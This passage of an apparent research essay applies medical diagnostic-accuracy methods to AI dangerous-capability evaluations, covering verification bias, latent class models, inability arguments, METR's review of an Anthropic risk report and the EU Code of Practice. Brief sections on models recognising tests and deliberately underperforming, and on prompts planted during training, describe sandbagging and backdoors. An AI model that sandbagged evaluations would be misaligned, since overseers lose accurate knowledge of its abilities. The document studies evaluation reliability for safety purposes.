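| Patients selected because of a referral for the test | – | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) |
| Partial verification | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

The 4.9 estimate comes from only five studies of two tests. The overestimate was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol problems, so the interval is very wide. The 1999 estimate of 3.0 is better evidence that comparing clearly sick people with clearly healthy ones inflates accuracy. A larger analysis, of 705 studies, found a significant effect only for differential verification, with a ratio of 1.8 (1.0–3.1). In that analysis, the direction and size of the other effects varied too much between tests to predict.

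Faults are also very common. Only 15 of the 218 evaluations met all eight criteria that Lijmer's team applied, and only one of the 487 studies in the 2006 analysis had no deficiency. That analysis left out uninterpretable results because fewer than half of the studies reported them. Medicine therefore offers no estimate of the bias from uninterpretable results, which most resemble refusals by an AI model.

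### Why partial verification seems harmless

The lack of a consistent effect from partial verification partly reflects the measure. The diagnostic odds ratio can also be calculated from counts:

diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives).

If doctors check only a tenth of the negative results, chosen at random, they find about a tenth of both the true negatives and the false negatives. The reduction cancels out in the odds ratio, which has true negatives in its numerator and false negatives in its denominator. In the heart-scan data described earlier, correcting for the unchecked patients lowered sensitivity by 16 percentage points and raised specificity by 45, but the odds ratio stayed at 6.6.

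A null result for the odds ratio therefore doesn't justify AI developers leaving negatives unchecked. A release decision depends on how many capable models the evaluation misses, and that number can multiply while the odds ratio stays the same. The analysis of 705 studies did examine sensitivity and specificity separately, and found that partial verification had no significant effect on either. But an average across many tests can hide large effects in some of them, such as the heart scan.

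The odds ratio also doesn't give decision-makers the predictive values they need. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) suggests that researchers report sensitivity and specificity instead of predictive values partly because they are easier to estimate. A multiplier such as 3.0 is therefore useful for ranking design faults, but it should not be used to correct the results of an AI evaluation.

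### What exists for AI

No study appears to have done for AI evaluations what these analyses did for diagnostic tests. The closest work measures how much scores or rankings change with the evaluation method, but it has no reference standard for judging which result is right.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models and identified 15 recurring faults. One benchmark stopped each model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the benchmark cut it off too early, and fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Most effects were far smaller. Changing the rule for extracting an answer from the same output moved the scores of the eight affected models by a median of 1.3 points, although one model's score moved by 79.7.

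In this audit, Berriche and colleagues could score the same output twice and change only one rule, which is an advantage over the medical analyses. Lijmer's team had to compare different studies, which may have differed in more than the fault in question. AI evaluators could run similar experiments for many faults on the medical list, for example by showing a grader the model's name in half of the cases. They could then measure how much each fault changes a score, but they would still need a reference standard to measure its effect on accuracy.

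Other papers have applied individual concepts from medical testing to AI. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a benchmark of 50 difficult X-rays and scans, acknowledges that its choice of hard cases introduces spectrum bias. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) treats a program that looks for faulty tasks as a test, and calculates how many known faults researchers would need to estimate its sensitivity.

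*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) comes closest to providing a checklist. It argues that two clinical tools for assessing bias do not transfer to comparisons between learning systems, because they assume that the study measures a treatment's effect. That objection does not apply to QUADAS, which assesses studies of test accuracy. The paper applies its own six-item tool, which covers equal information, equal budgets and control of leaked answers, among other things, to 43 studies. Of the 258 ratings, 32% were low risk of bias, 13% were high risk and 55% were unclear because the studies did not report enough.

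Poor reporting would also hamper a larger study. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared database with results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, but *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 5,079 reported results on the benchmark MMLU-Pro and found that 98% lacked the settings needed to verify them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 had copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports and only 8 included any third-party evaluation.

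### Few models in many setups

A diagnostic study draws its cases from a large population of patients. Frontier models are few, and many are versions of one another, so they are not a sample of independent cases. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 35 models known to have the dangerous ability. If one model in 20 had it, they would need to test about 700 models to find 35.

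This objection has little force at the attempt level, since evaluators can collect thousands of attempts and check a random sample. At the model level, a possible reply is to treat each combination of model and scaffold as a case. There are many more such combinations than models, and a release decision is about the systems that users will build.

How much this helps depends on how far results carry over between scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 attempts on 22 benchmarks of AI agents using generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. Reliability here means the share of the variation between cases that would persist under new conditions. In nine of the benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the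 underlying models.

Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10, because the uncertainty came mainly from having tried too few scaffolds. A scaffold that helps every model equally does not change their ranking, but a danger threshold depends on the score itself. Hardy and colleagues found scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

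Other studies suggest that scaffolds matter less:

- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.
- Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results on SWE-bench Verified. Among models and scaffolds that had appeared in several combinations, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%.

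The two sets of percentages are closer than they look, because the first divides up the variance in individual successes and failures, most of which comes from the tasks and from chance, while the second divides up only the differences between systems. The model accounted for nine times as much variance as the scaffold in the first study and about six times as much in the second. Bulut's interval for the scaffold's share is wide, from 2% to 39%, because 93 of the 111 models on the leaderboard had appeared in only one scaffold.

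These are averages over common scaffolds and ordinary programming tasks. They are consistent with the small differences METR found between its two test systems, but they do not rule out a setup as damaging as the one that discarded a model's reasoning in ARC-AGI-3. Even if a developer samples widely from the setups now in use, the sample may not include anything like the one an attacker will build next year.

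### Ability comes in degrees

A two-by-two table requires each case to have the target condition or not, but ability is a matter of degree. In item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school and university entrance tests, a common model gives the probability of success as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of success is 50%. One more unit of ability raises the probability to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. No point on this curve separates models that can do the task from models that cannot. Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of capability has assumed some theory of this kind, usually without stating it.

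Many diseases are matters of degree too, and doctors draw a line because they have to decide whether to treat. A score of 16 on a standard depression questionnaire, for example, can count as a positive screen. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) notes that prominent statistical guidelines assume a yes-or-no test and a yes-or-no disease. A developer who must decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards faces the same kind of choice.

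The dependence on the user also has a medical counterpart, since a mild heart condition may be disabling for an athlete but unimportant for an office worker. The target condition already includes the actor, and developers can also specify how much help counts, such as raising a novice's chance of completing a given procedure from 5% to at least 20%. This threshold is still arbitrary within limits, and two developers who set it differently will report different sensitivities for the same test.

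### Cases that react to the test

A model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas scanning most tumours does not change how they look. Medicine does have some experience with concealment. The alcohol questionnaire in the 2006 analysis relied on answers from people who might have wanted to hide their drinking, and researchers could still estimate how many cases it missed.

Medical studies of spectrum and verification bias had a reference standard that the patient could not easily influence. In AI, the index test and the reference standard usually both depend on the model's behaviour, so a model that underperforms on a simple screen may also underperform in an elaborate simulation. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous ability and 10 of those underperform on both tests, so neither detects it. The simulation, used as the reference standard, identifies the other 10, and the screen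 flags 9 of them. The screen's sensitivity would then be measured as 90% (9 of 10) when it is really 45% (9 of 20).

Evaluators can choose a reference standard that is harder for a model to influence, such as retraining a copy of it on the task or examining its internal activity. Neither is as independent as a biopsy, since retraining can change the ability being measured and evaluators have to interpret the internal activity. If there is a serious possibility that a model is deliberately underperforming, agreement between two behavioural tests is weaker evidence than agreement between a scan and a biopsy. For simpler systems, or tasks on which a model has no reason to underperform, the medical reasoning applies with little change.

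### No direct view of the catastrophe

Capability evaluations test for an ability, which evaluators can measure with harmless substitutes. Nobody can observe whether a model would have enabled a catastrophe, but this weakens the comparison with medicine less than it may seem to, because a separate risk estimate covers the steps from that ability to mass harm. Similarly, a test for high blood pressure doesn't have to predict whether each patient will have a stroke.

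Even so, the substitutes are imperfect, and medicine often has the same problem. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) examines statistical methods for estimating the accuracy of several tests when none is a gold standard, using tuberculosis as an example. A positive laboratory culture is almost conclusive, but culture misses many real cases. A threat simulation is similar because success shows that the ability exists, while failure could have many causes.

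Latent class models treat the true state as unknown and infer it from the pattern of agreement among several tests. Three tests have eight possible combinations of results, which give seven independent frequencies. If the tests make unrelated errors, that is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities). Two tests would give only three frequencies for five unknowns. More elaborate versions allow for correlated errors but need more data or stronger assumptions. AI developers would have trouble using either version, because they have few models to supply the data and their tests share scaffolds, elicitation methods and blind spots, which makes correlated errors likely.

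An imperfect reference standard can even leave a decision-maker less certain after a test. Statisticians call this dilation, and Obradović and Ziegler show that it can arise from standard clinical guidance. Suppose developers put the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 20%. The evaluation's specificity is 60%, but because of a poor reference standard they know only that its sensitivity is between 30% and 90%. The lower figure is possible if the most capable models tend to refuse. Bayes' theorem then gives these ranges:

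| | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% |
| After a positive result | 16% to 36% |
| After a negative result | 4% to 23% |

Either result replaces a single figure with a range that includes it. In general, this happens when the plausible values of sensitivity and specificity include one pair that adds up to exactly 100%, as in a useless test, and another pair that does not.

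Obradović and Ziegler applied this idea to an influential early study of chest scans for COVID-19. The scans detected 96.5% of the cases identified by an imperfect laboratory test, yet the data could not rule out dilation. The calculation gives no extra weight to the likelier values in the range, so a developer with good reason to think an AI evaluation is probably accurate can still learn from it. But high agreement with a weak reference standard does not by itself establish that a negative result is reassuring.

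### The average and the best performance

Diagnostic accuracy is an average over patients, while a severe attack may need only one success with the best available setup. Diagnostic accuracy can still apply if evaluators define the target condition as a best case. A pathologist who finds cancer in one of twelve tissue samples diagnoses cancer rather than averaging the samples. Similarly, developers can ask whether any affordable setup gives the actor the ability, and then how often their evaluation would detect that ability.

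A negative result in a capability evaluation covers only the prompts and scaffolds that evaluators tried. A biopsy has a similar limit, since it can miss a small tumour between two sampling points. But pathologists can use anatomy to decide where to sample, and they know from long experience how often twelve samples miss a tumour. Developers have no comparable guide to the possible prompts and scaffolds, so their sensitivity figure applies only to abilities that known methods can reveal.

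### Validity theory

Psychologists and educational researchers use validity theory to judge whether evidence justifies a particular claim, so the same test score can support one claim and not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

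They distinguish five kinds of validity:

- Content validity: whether the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity: whether its results agree with a validated standard or predict later outcomes.
- Construct validity: whether it measures the intended concept.
- External validity: whether the results hold in other settings.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the test.

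A diagnostic accuracy study mainly addresses criterion validity, and spectrum bias concerns content and external validity. Most items on the medical list presuppose a well-defined target condition. Pathologists broadly agree on what a tumour is, but it is less obvious that "reasoning" or "biological troubleshooting" is a single ability that models have to varying degrees.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked models no more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, although they should have if reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities. Across the three concepts for which the researchers compared scoring formats, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. One widely reported measure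 of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

A similar mismatch in a bottleneck assessment would matter for safety, because developers might believe they were measuring a specific laboratory skill when the score mostly reflected general ability or ease with multiple-choice questions. Checking the grader against experts would not expose the problem, since all the grades could be correct. The result does not prove that the concepts are meaningless, because one strong general ability could make models do well on everything. The benchmarks were also all single-turn, so agents working on long tasks might show clearer distinctions.

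Consequential validity also covers effects that diagnostic studies do not measure. Adopting a new scan does not change the tumours it is meant to detect, but developers can train models towards a benchmark once regulators or customers rely on it. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

But validity theory does not usually give an error rate. A developer may have excellent arguments that a test covers the right skills and still not know whether it misses 5% or 50% of capable models. Desai and colleagues note that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated in this sense, so a new one has no trusted standard for comparison.

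### Formal limits on finite tests

Other researchers study what a finite set of tests could establish even if grading were perfect and the model did not react to the tests. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, define a capability as a summary of a model's performance over a whole family of tasks. Whether evaluators can certify a capability depends on the kind of summary.

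Estimating a model's average performance is manageable. If evaluators draw tasks at random from the population they care about, the number they need depends on the margin of error and not on how the model works. If they care about several populations with nothing in common, they need a separate sample from each. If the populations overlap, evaluators can reweight one shared pool to serve them all, but they need more tasks as the mismatch between pool and population grows. Wu and colleagues measure this mismatch with the χ² divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. In the earlier example, where short tasks make up 80% of the pool and 30% of the population, their guarantee requires about 2.6 times as many tasks as direct sampling would.

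Even a million passed tests, however, may not show that a program works on every possible input. Imagine a program with about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, each 40 binary digits long. Either it never fails, or it fails on one unbroken run of about 275,000 inputs that starts at a random place. An evaluator who tries a million inputs has at most a one-in-four chance of hitting that run. If they miss it, all the tests pass and they cannot tell whether the program ever fails. Restricting attention to simple programs does not help, because a very short program can implement the rule "fail between these two numbers".

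For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent of a failure is a prompt that makes the model succeed at a harmful task. No feasible number of unsuccessful prompts would prove that such a prompt does not exist. The medical framework tends to obscure this, because using a sensitivity figure means assuming that the next capable model will resemble those in the validation study. The proof does not need that assumption and covers the worst case.

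The proof's generality also makes it a weak guide to practice. Real abilities are probably not confined to one random stretch of inputs, since a model that can explain a procedure in response to one prompt can usually do so for many similar ones. Wu and colleagues give an example in which structure makes testing easy. For one class of simple functions, any wrong function gives wrong answers on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests expose it. The proof also assumes an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs, but developers can look inside a model or retrain it.

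An attacker with no more information and no more attempts than the evaluator is also unlikely to find the rare prompt. This protection disappears if the attacker knows the prompt in advance, for example because someone planted it during training. It also weakens after release, when users together make far more attempts than any evaluator. In the example, a billion random inputs would hit the run of failures about 250 times on average.

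## From a negative result to a decision to release

A developer whose model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation still has to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, meaning a claim that the model could not carry out the harmful task even if nobody tried to stop it. Developers can occasionally make this argument without testing. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early text model whose architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. Nobody can tell from a modern model's architecture whether it could plan an attack on a network, so the argument depends on evaluations for abilities like that.

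### Five premises

The step from "the model failed the evaluation" to "the model lacks the ability" needs at least five premises, each open to problems described in earlier sections:

1. The tasks represent the danger. Spectrum bias undermines this premise if the tasks differ from the real work or test the wrong step of an attack.
2. The grader marked the failures correctly. The threats are partial verification bias, if nobody reads the failed attempts, and differential verification bias, if reviewers only skim them.
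3. The model had the information and tools that a real user would have. The threats are review bias, when the model knows less than it would in practice, and test execution, when it has a weak scaffold. Evaluators who record refusals as failures add a third, the mishandling of uninterpretable results.
4. The model made enough attempts. The main threat here is chance, although a low cap on tokens or tries is also a fault in test execution.
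5. Nothing relevant changes after release. The medical counterpart is a change in the patient between the test and the reference standard.

The argument also assumes that the model did not underperform on purpose.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why the first premise is hard to establish. Capability thresholds can be abstract, and turning them into tasks takes a great deal of threat modelling. Evaluators also have to use proxies, such as whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

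The third and fifth premises can fail by a wide margin. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the instances of a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. They conclude that evaluations establish lower bounds on ability but cannot establish upper bounds.

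They make an exception in principle for human misuse. If evaluators are better than any likely attacker at getting results from a model, their failure is evidence that attackers would fail too. They doubt that current evaluations meet this condition, and an attacker who obtains the model's weights is in almost the same position as the evaluators. Their general conclusion is right if an upper bound must be certain, but a release decision can rest on the probability that the model is capable. How much a failure lowers that probability depends on how often the evaluation would have detected a capable model.

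All five premises have to hold. Even if each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. An evaluation that catches capable models only when all five hold would therefore have a sensitivity of 59%.

### What zero successes can show

The fourth premise is the easiest to put into numbers. If a model's pass rate is p, the chance of no passes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the pass rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

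upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 60 attempts, the bound is 4.9%, close to the 5% given by the rule of thumb 3/n. It applies to the pass rate, which is lower than the true success rate when the grader rejects some successes. Dividing the bound by the grader's sensitivity corrects for this.

| Share of successes the grader catches | Bound on true success after 60 fails | Fails needed for a 1% bound |
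|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 74% | 6.6% | 404 |
| 20% | 24% | 1,497 |

The 74% is the grader's sensitivity in the 1,000-attempt example. These figures treat that sensitivity as known, and the bounds would be higher if evaluators had estimated it from a small sample.

A success rate of 4.9% can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. The 4.9% bound assumes that the 60 attempts were independent. If evaluators ran six tasks ten times each, and the model did the same thing every time on a given task, they have only six independent results, and the bound rises to 39%.

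In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test. The developer sets a maximum acceptable success rate and concludes that the model's success rate is below that maximum only if the observed results would be improbable at the maximum. Applying their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the policy claims based on them. The abstract does not name those evaluations.

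A small test of this kind can fail a model that is well under the limit. With a limit of 5%, zero successes in 59 attempts is enough to clear a model, but a model whose true rate is 1% would pass only 55% of the time. Allowing one success in 93 attempts gives the same protection against a dangerous model and clears the 1% model 76% of the time. Testing for several abilities also requires more attempts. With ten abilities and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one can be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the permitted error by ten, which raises the requirement for each ability from 59 attempts without a success to 104.

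They also describe a sequential test, in which evaluators reassess the evidence after every attempt and stop once it is strong enough to conclude that the model has or lacks the ability. When the model lacks the ability, this test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average. The saving matters most for long tasks, where each attempt is expensive.

Such tests cannot rule out rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how far a clean result from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the higher rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds by less than a quarter. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve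 its odds.

Kaur's remedy is a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones more sharply. As an illustration, suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10% of safe ones (a specificity of 90%). One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead (a specificity of 15%), five independent failures would be weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. A high attack success rate is therefore little evidence of a test's value.

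### From the score to the model

Even a tight bound on the success rate applies only to the tasks and setup that evaluators used. The release decision depends on the chance that the model has the ability despite its negative result, which is 1 minus the negative predictive value. The table gives this chance for an evaluation with 90% specificity, using the two sensitivities of the evaluation that looked accurate on clearly capable models and did worse on borderline ones.

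| Share of models with the ability | Chance of ability after a negative result, sensitivity 86% | Same, sensitivity 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 6% | 16% |
| 60% | 19% | 41% |

In the middle row, a developer who trusts the 86% figure thinks that one cleared model in 16 is dangerous, when the real figure is one in six.

Nobody knows what share of frontier models have a given dangerous ability, but it will probably rise. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify that a system is safe, notes that AI able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities. A negative result from an evaluation with the same sensitivity therefore becomes less reassuring with each generation of models.

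The chance of detection also depends on how far past the threshold a model is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, represent danger as a position on a scale. They assume that evaluators can rank their tests by the severity of the danger each one detects, and that a test for a level the model has not reached always comes out negative. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high. The probability that they notice a model has crossed a threshold is

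P(detection) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where r(u) is the sensitivity rate of the tests at danger level u, and the integral runs from the threshold to the model's true level.

If r is 2 at every level, evaluators detect the crossing 18% of the time when the model is 0.1 units past the threshold, 63% at 0.5 units and 86% at one unit.

The same formula gives the size of a safety margin. The chance that the estimate falls more than m units short of the true level is e^(−2m), which is 5% when m is 1.5. A developer who adds 1.5 units to the highest detected level would still underestimate about one model in twenty. If the tests were half as sensitive, the margin would have to be twice as large. A general margin can't account for a gap in the tests. If there are no tests for levels between 3 and 5, a model at 4.9 will get an estimate of 3 at most.

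Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump does not go unnoticed for long. Their model leaves out false positives and puts all danger on one scale. Evaluators also have no measured values of r. The model is more useful for comparing testing strategies than for estimating the risk of a particular AI model.

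### A company's argument under outside review

Published criticism of companies' evaluation reports often concerns how the companies draw conclusions from their results. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a detailed example. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its autonomy evaluations had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

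The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and another who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it. Even if every employee had chosen it, the survey would not have shown where below 50% their estimates fell.

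Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model didn't meet it.

The follow-up is a small example of differential verification. Anthropic rechecked the five answers that pointed towards danger and accepted the other eleven, so the recheck could only reduce the apparent danger. METR considered this a minor issue and saw no reason to think the company had pressed employees hard, though it received only summaries of the conversations. It considered the 50% option a significant problem. It also criticised the survey's wording, in which Anthropic presented the survey as a main input on whether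 to rule out the threshold and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also objected to the target condition. Anthropic had looked for full automation of research, but METR argued that progress could still speed up enormously, and bring the same risks, if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the model's months of public use without credible reports that it had substantially automated a risky field of science. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. The case shows that a correct conclusion can rest on weak evidence, which is a problem if the company reuses the method for its next model.

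METR expected Anthropic to correct two statements in the report by making clear that one respondent had never directly answered and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the scaffold improvements. METR withdrew two objections on that basis, but neither correction changes the answer options or adds respondents. METR (2026) published both versions of its review in May. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review for the next full report, in August, but did not, as Zvi (2026) points out in the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

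### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and following a voluntary code is one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later.

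The safety chapter, which a nonprofit reproduces online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, addresses every one of the five premises:

- Elicitation must be at least state of the art. It must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, match what the relevant misusers could achieve, and match the tools the product will have.
- Internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. The chapter's examples include large enough samples, statistical power, keeping test data out of training, reading transcripts and blinding human graders.
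- Evaluations also need external validity, which developers may show by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.
- Evaluators need adequate time, computing power and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower the scores.
- The safety margin must allow for under-elicitation, for improvements after the assessment, for safeguards that fail, and for uncertainties such as the past accuracy of similar assessments.

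Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable with this margin included. They must explain the margin to the EU's AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR had ten for its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. But the chapter sets no minimum sensitivity, sample size or margin, so two signatories could both comply while having very different chances of missing a dangerous model. Its reference to past accuracy comes closest to requiring measured sensitivity, but a developer who has never studied a model that passed its screen would have no record of misses to report.

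Developers must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what the tasks look like but too few to check the grading. If a fifth of the rejected attempts were really successes, five randomly chosen rejections would all be correct about a third of the time.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies reported about elicitation with the Code's requirement. The measures it records include flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and scores based on five tries in some evaluations of chemical and biological risks. Outsiders can use such a list to spot missing techniques, but not to determine how much further a stronger effort would have raised the scores.

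### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A false alarm wastes the developer's money and time, and the extra safeguards may block legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. A miss mostly harms people who had no part in the decision. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore accept more misses than the public would.

Let C be the cost of safeguards and L the expected harm from releasing a capable model without them, allowing for the chance that nobody misuses it. If safeguards prevent all of that harm, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is capable exceeds C/L. If L is ten times C, that threshold is 10%. In the earlier table, where 30% of models are capable, a model that tests negative still has a 6% chance of being capable if the evaluation's sensitivity is 86%, and a 16% chance if it is 59%. The developer should release the model without safeguards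 in the first case and add them in the second, even though the result is negative in both.

Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives the sensitivity an evaluation needs before a negative result can justify release without safeguards:

required sensitivity = 1 − specificity × [limit / (1 − limit)] × [(1 − share capable) / share capable].

With a specificity of 90%, the requirements are:

| Harm relative to cost of safeguards | Limit | Sensitivity needed, 30% of models capable | Sensitivity needed, 60% capable |
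|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 77% | 93% |
| 20 times | 5% | 89% | 97% |
| 100 times | 1% | 98% | 99.4% |

Developers would also need evidence that their evaluation reaches the required sensitivity. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 77%, the evaluation would have to flag 12 out of 12 models known to have the ability. To show that it is at least 98%, it would have to flag 149 out of 149. Several companies could conceivably assemble 12 such models by pooling their own, but they could not come close to 149.

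A safety margin is the best response when the capable models an evaluation misses are likely to score just below the threshold. UK AISI, in a template for inability arguments, advises that confidence should fall as results approach the threshold. A margin applies this advice by treating models slightly below the threshold as if they had crossed it. The evaluation with 59% sensitivity catches 95% of clearly capable models and half of the borderline ones. If a lower threshold caught 85% of the borderline models but reduced specificity from 90% to 70%, the chance that a cleared model is capable would fall from 16% to 7%. Among 100 models, 30 of them capable, the change would catch about 8 more capable models and add 14 false alarms. It is worth making if the harm is at least 2.7 times the cost of safeguards.

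Margins work badly when the error is large and sudden. A developer would have had to treat a 5% score as dangerous to allow for the scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%. Barnett and Thiergart raise a related objection to margins based on warning signs, which depend on milder abilities appearing well before dangerous ones. The gap may be smaller than expected, or one improvement in elicitation may bring out both kinds of ability at once.

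A second test helps if it does not share the first test's blind spots. With the same 16% chance and harm at 10C, releasing without safeguards has an expected cost of 1.6C, while adding them costs C. The developer could instead run a second test and add safeguards only if it is positive. The table gives the expected cost of that plan, assuming a specificity of 90% and excluding the cost of the test.

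| Second test | Expected cost | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 86%, independent errors | 0.45C | 0.55C |
| Sensitivity 59%, independent errors | 0.85C | 0.15C |
| Misses 80% of the capable models that the first test missed | 1.42C | Nothing |

In the last case the developer should add safeguards at once, even if the second test is free. Rerunning the first evaluation with more attempts would often be such a case, because it fixes only the fourth premise. A second test's errors are more likely to be independent of the first's if another team designs the tasks, grades them differently and elicits the ability by another method, such as retraining the model.

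When the harm is very large relative to the cost of safeguards, it is better to assume that the model is capable and add them without waiting for proof. If the harm is 100 times that cost, even the best second test in the table leaves an expected cost of 2.5C, compared with C for safeguards. The same policy is better when most new models probably have the ability, or when every available test shares the same weakness. It can also save money on evaluations, since a developer that will add safeguards anyway gains less from a precise result.

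The weakness of assuming capability is that the safeguards must then work everywhere. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they did not run on its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). If safeguards prevent only half of the harm, the model must be twice as likely to be capable before they are worth using, and the other half of the harm remains. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on safeguards at all, since users can remove them. Assuming capability then means keeping the weights private, and C includes everything that researchers and companies would have gained from an open release.

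## A published cyber evaluation appraised with the medical checklist

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. The company's published tests suit QUADAS-3, the medical checklist, because they combine automatically scored benchmarks with a large search for real flaws, and outsiders have since checked some of the results. The checklist was written for medical studies, so applying it to an AI model takes some adaptation.

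### How QUADAS-3 works

Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026), in *QUADAS-3*, revised the version that medical reviewers had been using, QUADAS-2. Reviewers now work through six phases:

1. State the question that the review should answer.
2. Describe the ideal test accuracy trial for that question.
3. Draw a flow diagram of the study.
4. Identify the accuracy estimates to assess.
5. Assess each estimate for risk of bias and for applicability.
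6. Make an overall judgement of each estimate.

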